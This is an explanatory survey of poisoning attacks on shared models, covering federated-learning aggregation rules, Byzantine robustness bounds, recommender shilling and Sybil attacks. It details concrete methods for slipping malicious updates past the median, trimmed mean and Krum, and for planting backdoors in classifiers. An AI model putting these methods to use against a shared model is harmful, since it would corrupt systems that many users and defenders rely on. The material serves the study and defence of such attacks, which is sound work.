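# What federated learning and recommender shilling research shows about poisoning shared models

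## How do contributors shape a shared model, and how can they poison it?

In a poisoning attack, an attacker submits bad data or bad training results during a machine-learning model's training, and the errors end up in the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms.

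Models that many parties train together are especially exposed to poisoning. Phone owners improve a shared keyboard by typing on it, strangers' ratings determine which films a website recommends, and analysts at one company correct an alarm system that a thousand other companies use. A contributor is anyone whose data, ratings, judgements or training results feed such a model, and a dishonest one gains some influence over what all the others receive. Researchers have measured that influence mainly in federated learning and recommender systems. In both, it depends heavily on the arithmetic that combines the contributions.

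### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google as a way to train on phone data without collecting it. What people type and photograph is good training material but private, so the data stay on the phone and only the model travels. A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the predictions fit the data better. The participating devices are the clients, and a central server coordinates them in rounds:

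1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model, wₜ.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data. It splits its examples into small batches and, for each batch b, takes one step: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b). Here ℓ measures the model's error on the batch, the gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. A client may go through its data several times.
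3. Each client k sends its adjusted parameters, wᵏₜ₊₁, back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the model for the next round:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

In this formula, nₖ is the number of examples on client k and n is the total for all clients in the round, so a client with ten times as many examples gets ten times the weight. The server never receives the data, so it must either accept each client's reported count without verification or ignore it.

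Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 2.0, and four clients with equally many examples. They return 2.1, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.2, and the average is 2.15. If the fourth client returns −8 instead, the average falls to −0.4, and all four clients start the next round from that value. The median with −8 included would be 2.1, which is why researchers have proposed replacing the average with formulas that are less sensitive to extreme values.

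Later papers often write the round in a form that allows such replacements. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), each client sends only its update, the difference gₖ = wᵏ − wₜ between its trained model and the model it received. The server then computes wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · f(g₁, …, gₘ), where η is now the server's own learning rate, m is the number of clients in the round and f is the aggregation rule. Choices of f include the mean and the per-parameter median.

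Federated learning is attractive because it keeps clients' examples private, but that privacy also prevents anyone at the server from checking whether they make sense. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the averaging does not require knowing who sent which update, so clients could submit theirs without identifying information. They listed corrupted updates among the practical problems of a real deployment and left them for others to solve.

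How often a malicious client takes part depends on the kind of federation. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, typically phones, and the server selects a small fraction of them each round. If one client in a thousand is malicious and the server picks 50 per round, a malicious client takes part in about one round in twenty. Cross-silo systems connect at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

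Honest clients also differ, a condition known as heterogeneity. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases and so record very different diagnoses. A defender who searches for odd-looking updates will find some from honest clients with unusual data, and an attacker can hide among them.

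### Predicting a rating from similar users

Recommender systems combine contributions more selectively. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes one built for Usenet, the discussion network of the early internet, where readers scored articles from 1 to 5. Its method, called collaborative filtering, is based on the premise that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The software correlates a reader's past ratings with those of every other reader, using only the articles that both have rated. The correlations range from −1, for consistent disagreement, to +1, for perfect agreement. The software then predicts a missing rating by averaging the other readers' ratings, weighted by these correlations.

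In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues use the example of a small bookshop with eight customers and ratings from 0 (strong dislike) to 1. Alice has not read Item 6, and the shop has to decide whether to recommend it to her. Here are five of the customers.

| Customer | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
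| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | – |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

User 3 has the taste closest to Alice's and disliked the book, Item 6. A system that uses only the nearest neighbour therefore predicts 0.0 for Alice. A system that uses the nearest three takes a weighted average, (0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) / (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33), and predicts 0.11, so neither system recommends the book to her.

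Eve, who is selling Item 6, opens an account for an invented customer who rates the first four books exactly as Alice did and gives Item 6 a 1.0. The fake profile correlates perfectly with Alice's, so it becomes Alice's nearest neighbour and the prediction rises from 0.0 to 1.0. Consulting three neighbours would not protect Alice if Eve added a second fake customer who copies User 3 on everything except Item 6. The three nearest would then be the two fakes and User 3, and their weighted average would be 0.67.

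Researchers call this a shilling attack. It is a "push" if it promotes an item and a "nuke" if it demotes one. As Burke and colleagues acknowledge, Eve knows an implausible amount about the other customers in this example. Much of the shilling research is about how well an attacker can do with less knowledge.

A fake profile in this kind of recommender changes predictions only for the users it resembles, so Eve has to decide whom to imitate. This differs from federated averaging, where a bad update changes the one model that all clients receive.

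### A pooled security service

Large organisations employ analysts to read the alerts from their security software, most of which turn out to be harmless. A pooled security service sells such software to many organisations, its tenants. When the software flags something, such as a login from an unusual country, an analyst at that tenant investigates and records a verdict: true positive if the attack was real, false positive if the detector was mistaken, or benign positive if the detector correctly identified the activity but it was legitimate, such as an authorised security test. The provider gathers these verdicts and descriptions of the alerts from all its tenants, and trains a shared model to predict the verdict from the description. Every tenant then receives the model's output, including tenants whose analysts have never seen that kind of alert. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security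 Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes one such service, Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response. Its tenants supply labelled examples, much as bookshop customers supply ratings, and the provider trains the model on its own machines.

### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples or labels that a contributor supplies, while the contributor's software runs as intended. NIST describes several large campaigns from around 2016 in which attackers tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails, hoping their later malicious messages would get through.

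In model poisoning, the attacker sends the server a manipulated update instead of tampering with the training data. If fifty companies train an intrusion detector by federated learning, someone who controls the client program at one of them can discard the update it computed and send any list of numbers instead. The theoretical literature calls such a client Byzantine, a term that covers faulty machines as well as malicious ones, since the server cannot distinguish them.

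The manipulation can be simple. In *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), the attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and sends the update g = λ(w′ − wₜ) in every round, where λ is a large number. The difference w′ − wₜ points from the current model wₜ towards w′, and λ makes the pull strong. The attacker needs no training data and no information beyond the model that the server hands out anyway. Sending random noise would be simpler, but Cao and Gong suspect that random updates partly cancel out across rounds, whereas theirs always push towards w′.

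Model poisoning gives an attacker more freedom per client than data poisoning does. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain why using the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no dataset can make an intact client program report a gradient of 50 there, but a tampered program can. To tamper with the program, though, an attacker has to break into the device and stay hidden on it, while data poisoning requires only influence over what the device records.

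A tenant of a pooled security service sends no updates, so ordinary membership gives it no way to carry out model poisoning. It does supply labels, in the form of its analysts' verdicts. Many data-poisoning studies assume the attacker lacks that power. They examine "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker can alter examples but somebody else labels them, as happens when a stranger uploads a file to a malware-sharing site and antivirus engines classify it. According to NIST, research on targeted attacks focuses on clean labels because an attacker who controls the labels can succeed too easily, by inserting a few mislabeled examples from which the model will learn the wrong label.

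### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In one early experiment that NIST describes, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough.

NIST says that such damage is usually noticeable because the standard performance measures fall sharply. But Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a smaller loss, of a few points of accuracy, may go unnoticed for a long time because the operator cannot know how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

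A targeted attack causes a chosen error on chosen inputs but leaves the model working on others. NIST cites an incident at VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples and scan results. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the service misclassify that family. Overall accuracy barely reflects an error this narrow, because the affected inputs make up a tiny part of any test.

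A backdoor is a targeted error that appears whenever the input contains a feature or trigger the attacker chose. Severi and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, built backdoors into malware classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. An attacker with a working backdoor like this can add the trigger to malicious files written long after training. Some backdoors need no added trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention an image classifier that misclassifies cars photographed in front of stripes, so the attacker only has to wait for such pictures to appear.

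An attacker's aim and method vary independently. For example, a tenant that files false verdicts to hide one intrusion technique is using data poisoning for a targeted attack, while a hijacked phone that sends doctored updates to plant a trigger is using model poisoning to create a backdoor.

### One attacker, many identities

All of these attacks get stronger as the attacker controls more contributors, and the easiest way to control many may be to invent them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this practice and analysed it for peer-to-peer networks, which store the same file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. That protection fails if the several machines are really one. In a pooled security service, a Sybil attack would mean registering forty shell companies as tenants and filing the same false verdict from each, which would defeat a rule that accepts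 a verdict once ten tenants agree.

Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, which are all that a remote computer can observe. A trusted authority can vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity. Without one, the only direct test is to set every identity a task that a single entity could not perform several times over, such as a hard computational puzzle with a deadline. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test ρ times. And unless everyone takes the test simultaneously, the attacker can pass it for one identity, then reuse the same resources for the next. Douceur concluded that large systems without a central authority cannot realistically prevent the attack.

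If a system withstands a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g identities, the system withstands only about a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, if φ is 20% and each attacker has ten identities, the system withstands about 2% bad entities.

Federated learning and pooled security services do have a central operator who could act as the authority, but researchers disagree about how far to trust that operator to keep out fake participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep Sybils out. They say a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong assume the opposite, because free emulator software lets one computer pose as many Android phones. The attacker owns the emulated phones, so there is no anti-malware program to get past. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also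 treats fake clients as cheaper than hijacked ones. The disagreement is about how easily an attacker can register fake clients. Registering with a pooled security service means becoming a customer, so an attacker creating a fake tenant must pay what the vendor charges and pass any checks it makes.

### What the percentages count

Studies of poisoning usually report the attacker's strength as a percentage, but the denominator varies, partly because some attackers hijack existing clients while others invent new ones. Hijacking leaves the total number of clients unchanged, so the natural measure is the malicious share of all clients. When attackers add fake clients, researchers tend to report the fakes as a percentage of the original genuine clients.

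Suppose a service has 1,000 genuine tenants who file 100 verdicts each, and an attacker adds 200 fake tenants who file 10 false verdicts each. Four conventions describe this one attack:

| What the percentage compares | Calculation | Result | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients with all clients | 200 / 1,200 | 16.7% | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Fake clients with genuine clients | 200 / 1,000 | 20% | Cao and Gong |
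| Fake profiles with genuine profiles ("attack size") | 200 / 1,000 | 20% | Shilling studies |
| Poisoned examples with all examples | 2,000 / 102,000 | 2.0% | Many data-poisoning studies |

A fake-to-genuine ratio r converts to a share of the total s by the formula s = r / (1 + r), so 20% becomes 0.20 / 1.20, or 16.7%. The reverse is r = s / (1 − s). The choice of measure hardly matters for small attacks, since a ratio of 1% is a share of 0.99%, but it matters a good deal for large ones. Cao and Gong's standard setting has 100 fake clients beside 1,000 genuine ones, which they count as 10% and which is 9.1% of the total. The full bookshop example of Burke and colleagues has five fake profiles and eight genuine customers, which is an attack size of 62.5% and a share of 38.5%.

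A group's share of the examples depends on how much each contributor supplies, so it can't be calculated from the group's share of contributors alone. If the 200 fake tenants filed 1,000 verdicts each, they would account for two thirds of the training data, but the first three percentages in the table would not change.

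## How many malicious clients can an aggregation rule withstand in theory?

A plain mean withstands none. As Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, a single Byzantine client can make the server adopt any update the attacker likes. Suppose the server combines the updates V₁, …, Vₙ of n clients with fixed weights, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, and the attacker controls the last client and wants the result to be U. That client sends

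Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. The mean is the case in which every weight is 1/n. If nine honest clients send values that average 1 and the attacker wants a mean of −5, the tenth client sends −59.

To move the mean to an exact value, an attacker must know the other clients' updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. An attacker without this knowledge can still distort the mean. If nine clients send updates that average 1 and the tenth sends 100, the mean is 10.9. The server could prevent this by giving the tenth client a weight of zero, but only if it knew which client was malicious.

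### Four rules that limit the damage

Let the nine honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the malicious one 100.

To take the **median**, the server sorts the ten values and averages the fifth and sixth, which gives 1.0 here. A real update has many parameters, and the server does this for each one. The attacker gains nothing by sending a million instead of 100, because this doesn't change the order of the values.

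For a **trimmed mean**, the server again handles each parameter separately, sorting the values, discarding a fixed number at each end and averaging the rest. Discarding one at each end removes 0.7 and 100 and leaves an average of 1.04. The operator has to choose in advance how many values to discard at each end, and *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) states that this number must be at least the number of malicious clients. If eight clients send 1 and two send 100, discarding one value at each end leaves one of the 100s, and the average is 13.4.

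**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps just one. Two colluding clients can defeat the obvious way of choosing it, which is to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and one malicious client sends 100, which pulls the mean away from the honest values. Its partner sends 12, the mean of all ten values. The partner's total squared distance is 8,712 and an honest client's is 9,922, so the server picks 12.

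Krum removes the decoy's influence by ignoring distant updates. For n clients, of which at most f are malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
3. Adopt the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

With f = 2, an honest client in the decoy example scores 0 because its six neighbours also sent 1, while the partner scores 726. In the example with a single 100, Krum picks 1.0. Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so at most three of ten clients can be malicious. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with little noise relative to the length of the true gradient.

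With **norm-bounding**, the server shrinks any update whose length (norm) exceeds a threshold τ to length τ, then averages all the updates. With τ = 2, the 100 becomes 2 and the mean is 1.1. Because the server keeps every update, malicious clients retain some influence, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that clipping has no effect on an update the attacker keeps below the threshold. If honest updates all have length h and point the same way, attackers who send updates of length τ in the opposite direction reverse the average once their share of clients exceeds h / (h + τ). That share is one third for h = 1 and τ = 2, and 9% if the threshold is ten times the honest length.

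| Rule | Result for the nine honest values and 100 | Most malicious clients among ten that a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9 | 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.04 | As many as it cuts at each end, up to 4 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 3 |
| Norm-bounding at 2 | 1.1 | None established |

The last entry follows Shejwalkar and colleagues, who list norm-bounding's theoretical robustness as not established. Centred clipping, a closely related rule that limits how far each update may lie from a guess at the average, does have a proven guarantee. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) states that this guarantee covers up to 10% malicious clients.

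Krum has a particular weakness in large models. Suppose two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 on each of a million parameters, so the distance between them is 10. A malicious update can shift one parameter by about 7, seven hundred times the usual difference, and match the honest average on all the others. It is then no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) used this slack to argue that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a useless model. Their remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates, then trims the extreme values of each parameter within that set. With n clients, it tolerates only (n − 3)/4 malicious ones, which means one when there are ten clients.

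### What a malicious minority costs

Staying below the limit does not make the attack harmless. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much error remains. Suppose n clients hold q examples each, all from the same distribution, and a share α of the clients is malicious. With the trimmed mean, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

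α/√q + 1/√(qn)

The term 1/√(qn) is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, and α/√q is the error the attackers add. Using the median adds a further 1/q. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the formula for strongly convex problems, whose error surface is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

With 100 clients and 10,000 examples each, the sampling error is 0.001. Ten malicious clients add another 0.001, doubling the error. If the federation grows to 10,000 clients and 10% are still malicious, the sampling error falls to 0.0001 but the attackers' part remains 0.001. Recruiting more honest clients reduces the attackers' part only if it lowers the malicious share. More data per client reduces it even if the share stays the same, because honest clients then agree more closely and a false value must be closer to theirs to go unnoticed.

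These figures leave out the number of parameters, d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) includes it, and the error term due to attackers then grows with √d for the median and with d for the trimmed mean. For a network with a million parameters, those factors are a thousand and a million. These results are upper bounds, so the real error may be far smaller, but bounds this loose are of little use for a large network.

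### Why half is the limit

Suppose five of ten clients send 1 and the other five send −1, and one group is honest and the other malicious. No formula can identify the honest group from the updates alone, because the updates would be the same whichever group it was. If six clients are malicious, any rule that follows the majority would follow the attackers.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient κ as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case. A κ of 0 would be perfect. The paper shows that a rule can be robust only if fewer than half the clients are malicious, and that with f malicious clients out of n, κ is at least f / (n − 2f). For 100 clients, this minimum is 0.125 with 10 malicious clients, 0.75 with 30, 4.5 with 45 and 24.5 with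 49, so protection weakens well before malicious clients reach half.

A server needs information beyond the clients' updates to overcome a malicious majority. If it had its own clean data, it could compute a trustworthy gradient and check each update against it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) sets such methods aside because clean data are often unavailable. Fake clients also count towards the limit, so a Sybil attack can create a malicious majority.

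In a cross-device system, the relevant majority is among the clients the server selects for a given round. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least half will be malicious in about one round in thirty. With 50 clients per round, this happens about twice in a million rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier analyses for assuming that every round has more participants than there are malicious clients in total. A system that selects 50 phones from millions cannot guarantee this.

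### Hiding inside honest variation

When malicious clients are a minority, the median always falls within the range of the honest values, but that range can include bad answers. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which an honest client sent, but its sign is the opposite of the honest average's, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

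Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built a general attack on this slack. It does not require access to honest clients' data:

1. The attacker's clients train normally. From their results the attacker estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each parameter across all clients.
2. The attacker works out how many honest clients must lie even farther from the mean than the malicious value for that value to become the median. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, a majority is 26, so two honest clients are enough.
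3. The attacker looks up the largest z for which that many honest clients probably lie beyond μ + zσ.
4. Every malicious client sends μ + zσ for every parameter.

For this case, Baruch and colleagues calculate z = 1.75, the value that 4% of a normal distribution exceeds. That 4% is two clients out of all 50, but only 26 are honest, so a z of about 1.4 would be safer for the attacker. A smaller malicious group has to stay much closer to the mean. With ten malicious clients out of 50, 16 of the 40 honest ones must lie farther out, which limits z to about 0.25.

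The same trick works on Krum, for a different reason. Honest updates scatter in all directions, so two of them are typically about 2dσ² apart in squared distance across d parameters. An update shifted by one σ on every parameter is just as far from the honest ones, but its copies are at distance zero. Baruch and colleagues' experiments used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, so Krum would add up the squared distances from each client to its 37 nearest neighbours and pick the client with the lowest total. An honest client would score about 74 in units of dσ². A malicious client would score only about 52, because 11 of its neighbours are copies, so Krum would adopt the malicious update.

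The plain mean resists this attack better than the robust rules. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5σ, the mean moves by only 0.36σ. But the operator cannot rely on this, because the attacker could have one client send an enormous value in case the server uses the mean. Besides sabotaging the model, shifts of this size can also get a backdoor past the robust rules.

None of this contradicts the proofs. They allow an error in proportion to the spread of the honest updates, and the attack introduces as much error as they allow, in the same direction every round. One remedy is to reduce the spread with momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. If the newest gradient gets a weight of 10%, the random noise in what a client sends falls to about 23% of its former size, which also reduces the error an attacker can introduce. Ruan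 and colleagues proved that momentum removes the part of the attackers' damage that is due to random noise. The part due to real differences between clients' data remains.

### When honest clients see different things

Suppose ten honest companies train an intrusion detector together, and one parameter controls how strongly it reacts to a rare attack technique. Three companies have seen the technique and send an update of +1, while the other seven have no examples of it and send 0. The mean is 0.3, so the detector starts to learn the technique. The median is 0 in this round and every later one, so a detector that uses the median never learns it. Krum, when set to tolerate three malicious clients, also picks 0, as does a trimmed mean that cuts three values at each end. Clipping updates at 2 before averaging keeps the mean at 0.3 because no update exceeds the limit.

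Now suppose the three companies are malicious and the "technique" is a harmless administration tool. The server receives the same ten numbers, but the right answer is 0 instead of 0.3. Any answer the server computes from those numbers will be at least 0.15 off in one of the two situations.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a general lower bound. Let δ be the malicious share and ζ² the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are problems on which the squared gradient of the final model stays at or above a constant times

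δζ²

The gradient would be zero at the best model, so this measures how far short of that model training stops. Doubling the malicious share doubles the floor, and doubling the typical difference between honest clients quadruples it. Running more rounds does not lower the floor, and neither does collecting more examples from each client if the clients' circumstances really differ.

Robust rules can fail on such data even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using twenty honest clients whose data differed and in which some digits were much rarer than others. Accuracy was 98.75% with the mean but 80.36% with the median, because the model trained with the median learned only the most common digits. An attacker can make this worse with a "mimic" attack, in which the malicious clients all copy one honest client. For example, if six of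 ten honest companies have seen a technique and send 1, while the other four send 0, the median is 1. If three malicious newcomers copy a company that sent 0, there are seven zeros and six ones, and the median drops to 0. No filter can catch the copies by their content, since they are identical to what an honest company sent.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a partial fix. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. If three companies out of ten send +1 and the rest send 0, the three land in different groups of two about two-thirds of the time. The group averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their median is 0.5. Otherwise the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.3. But three attackers sending +1 would produce the same 0.33. With groups of size s, the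 share of contaminated averages can be up to s times the original share of malicious clients, so bucketing recovers the rare signal but gives up some protection.

### How disagreement lowers the limit

Heterogeneity also reduces the number of malicious clients that any algorithm can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe it with two numbers. G measures how much honest clients still disagree at the best shared model, and B measures how fast their disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. Formally, the average squared difference between a client's gradient and the honest average ∇L is at most G² + B²‖∇L‖². They proved that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee unless

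f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The limit is the usual one half when B = 0, and it falls to one third when B² = 1, a quarter when B² = 2 and a tenth when B² = 8. Below the limit, the remaining error is at least proportional to G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of f clients pulls the model strongly towards a point z, and another group of f pulls it equally strongly towards 0. The remaining clients also pull towards 0, but only weakly. Either strong group could be the malicious one, and the remaining clients provide little evidence about which. Because their data hardly constrain the model, z can lie very far from 0 without violating the assumption about honest disagreement. Similarly, in the detector example, seven companies with no experience of a technique provide little evidence about whether the other three are right.

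Ruan and colleagues found in 2026 that, under these conditions, the unavoidable error of a rule with coefficient κ is of the order κG² / (1 − κB²). Inserting the smallest possible κ, f / (n − 2f), gives exactly the expression of Allouah and colleagues. Most rules have a larger κ, so κB² reaches 1 and their guarantees fail with fewer malicious clients.

With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's κ between 1.2 and 6.6, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.125. If B² = 1, the general limit is one third malicious clients, but Krum has already lost this guarantee at 10%. Multi-Krum, which averages the updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping one, does better. Engineers have long preferred it, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves that a slightly adapted version is robust against any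 malicious minority. Bareilles and colleagues added bounds that put Multi-Krum's κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for the same 100 clients when the rule averages 90 updates.

The error floor in the lower bounds vanishes if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because G is then 0. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is typical of large neural networks, which have enough parameters to fit all clients' data. As training proceeds, the honest gradients shrink towards zero together, and an attacker who keeps trying to move the model stands out. They proved that when G is 0, training can reach the best model, provided that B² is small enough relative to the malicious share. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise treats G = 0 as a case in which the server can easily exclude malicious clients. But a single model can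 fit all the data only if honest clients agree on the right answer for the same input. If one company labels a remote-access tool as malicious and another labels it as authorised, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, no model can fit both labels, however many parameters it has.

### Attackers who can only change labels

All these limits assume that a malicious client can send anything. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker attacker, who mislabels examples but runs the training software faithfully. Its example is users in a large organisation who mark spam as legitimate to spoil a shared filter. A tenant that files false verdicts attacks in a similar way.

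Such an attacker can move a gradient only a limited distance from the honest average. If that distance is at most A, a share δ of poisoned clients can move the plain mean by at most δA. Robust rules limit that influence further, but they also discard updates from honest clients in the minority. Peng and colleagues proved that when honest clients differ enough, losing this information adds more error than the false labels do. In that case the mean has a smaller error bound than the leading robust rules, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned clients. The result requires A to be moderate compared with the differences among honest clients. Peng and colleagues proved that A is bounded for softmax regression, a simple type of classifier, and relied on experiments to show the same for neural networks.

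## What share of clients makes a federated model worse for everyone?

The theoretical limits mark where guarantees end, but a model can lose accuracy well before that point or stay accurate beyond it. Researchers measure the loss from an untargeted attack by simulating a federation. They divide a public dataset among simulated clients, make some of them malicious and test the finished model. The share of malicious clients in these studies ranges from 0.01% to 50%, mainly because researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could control.

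### Twenty malicious clients in a hundred

Early studies used conditions that favored the attacker. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, they typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, made 20% to 50% of them malicious, and had every client take part in every round.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In each round, the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then pushes it the other way as far as the aggregation rule allows. Suppose honest training would raise a parameter, and the 80 honest clients send values between 0.7 and 1.3. The 20 malicious clients then send values just below 0.7. A trimmed mean that cuts 20 values at each end discards all the malicious values, but it also discards the 20 highest honest ones. The average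 of the 60 that remain is therefore too low. Against Krum, the malicious clients send near-copies of one update, as in the attack of Baruch and colleagues, and the attacker searches for the largest shift at which Krum will still select one of them.

The table gives the resulting error rates of neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from cancer patients.

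| Dataset | Rule | Error without attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST | Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST | Median | 17% | 57% | 63% |

The defender has one advantage in the tests behind these figures, because the server is given the exact number of malicious clients and trims accordingly. In further tests on MNIST, the attacks became effective once more than 10% to 15% of clients were malicious.

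Data poisoning by the same 20 clients did much less harm. When they flipped the labels of their MNIST examples, the error was 10% with Krum, 7% with the trimmed mean and 16% with the median. Fang and colleagues also tried the leading data-poisoning method of the time, which needed ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000. Those examples raised the error under plain averaging from 10% to at most 15%, while model poisoning raised it to as much as 69%.

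In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published attacks that search in every round for the largest malicious shift that still gets past the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe these attacks as much stronger than those of Fang and colleagues, but Xie, Fang and Gong found little difference in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024). They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a trimmed mean and 240 malicious clients alongside 1,200 genuine ones. The error was 35% without an attack, 50% with the attack of Fang and colleagues, and between 49% and 53% with three variants of the 2021 attack.

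### What it costs to compromise a client

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could assemble malicious shares like these in a real system. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, trains by federated learning and has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean controlling 250 million phones. They propose ceilings of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

The maximum share of clients an attacker can control is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to take over the device. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build such a network by compromising a popular app. The attacker must then evade anti-malware software and Android's integrity checks, and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training software changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone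 with such access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share, but could probably also control the server and so would not need to poison the model through clients.

Their comparison of realistic conditions with those in earlier studies of untargeted attacks covers more than the malicious share:

| Condition | What Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical | Earlier studies |
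|---|---|---|
| Setting | Cross-device with either kind of poisoning; cross-silo with data poisoning only | Cross-silo with model poisoning |
| Total clients | 1,000 to 10 billion (cross-device); 2 to 100 (cross-silo) | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round | A small fraction (cross-device); all (cross-silo) | All |
| Malicious clients | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning; up to 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
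| Poisoned examples per malicious client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

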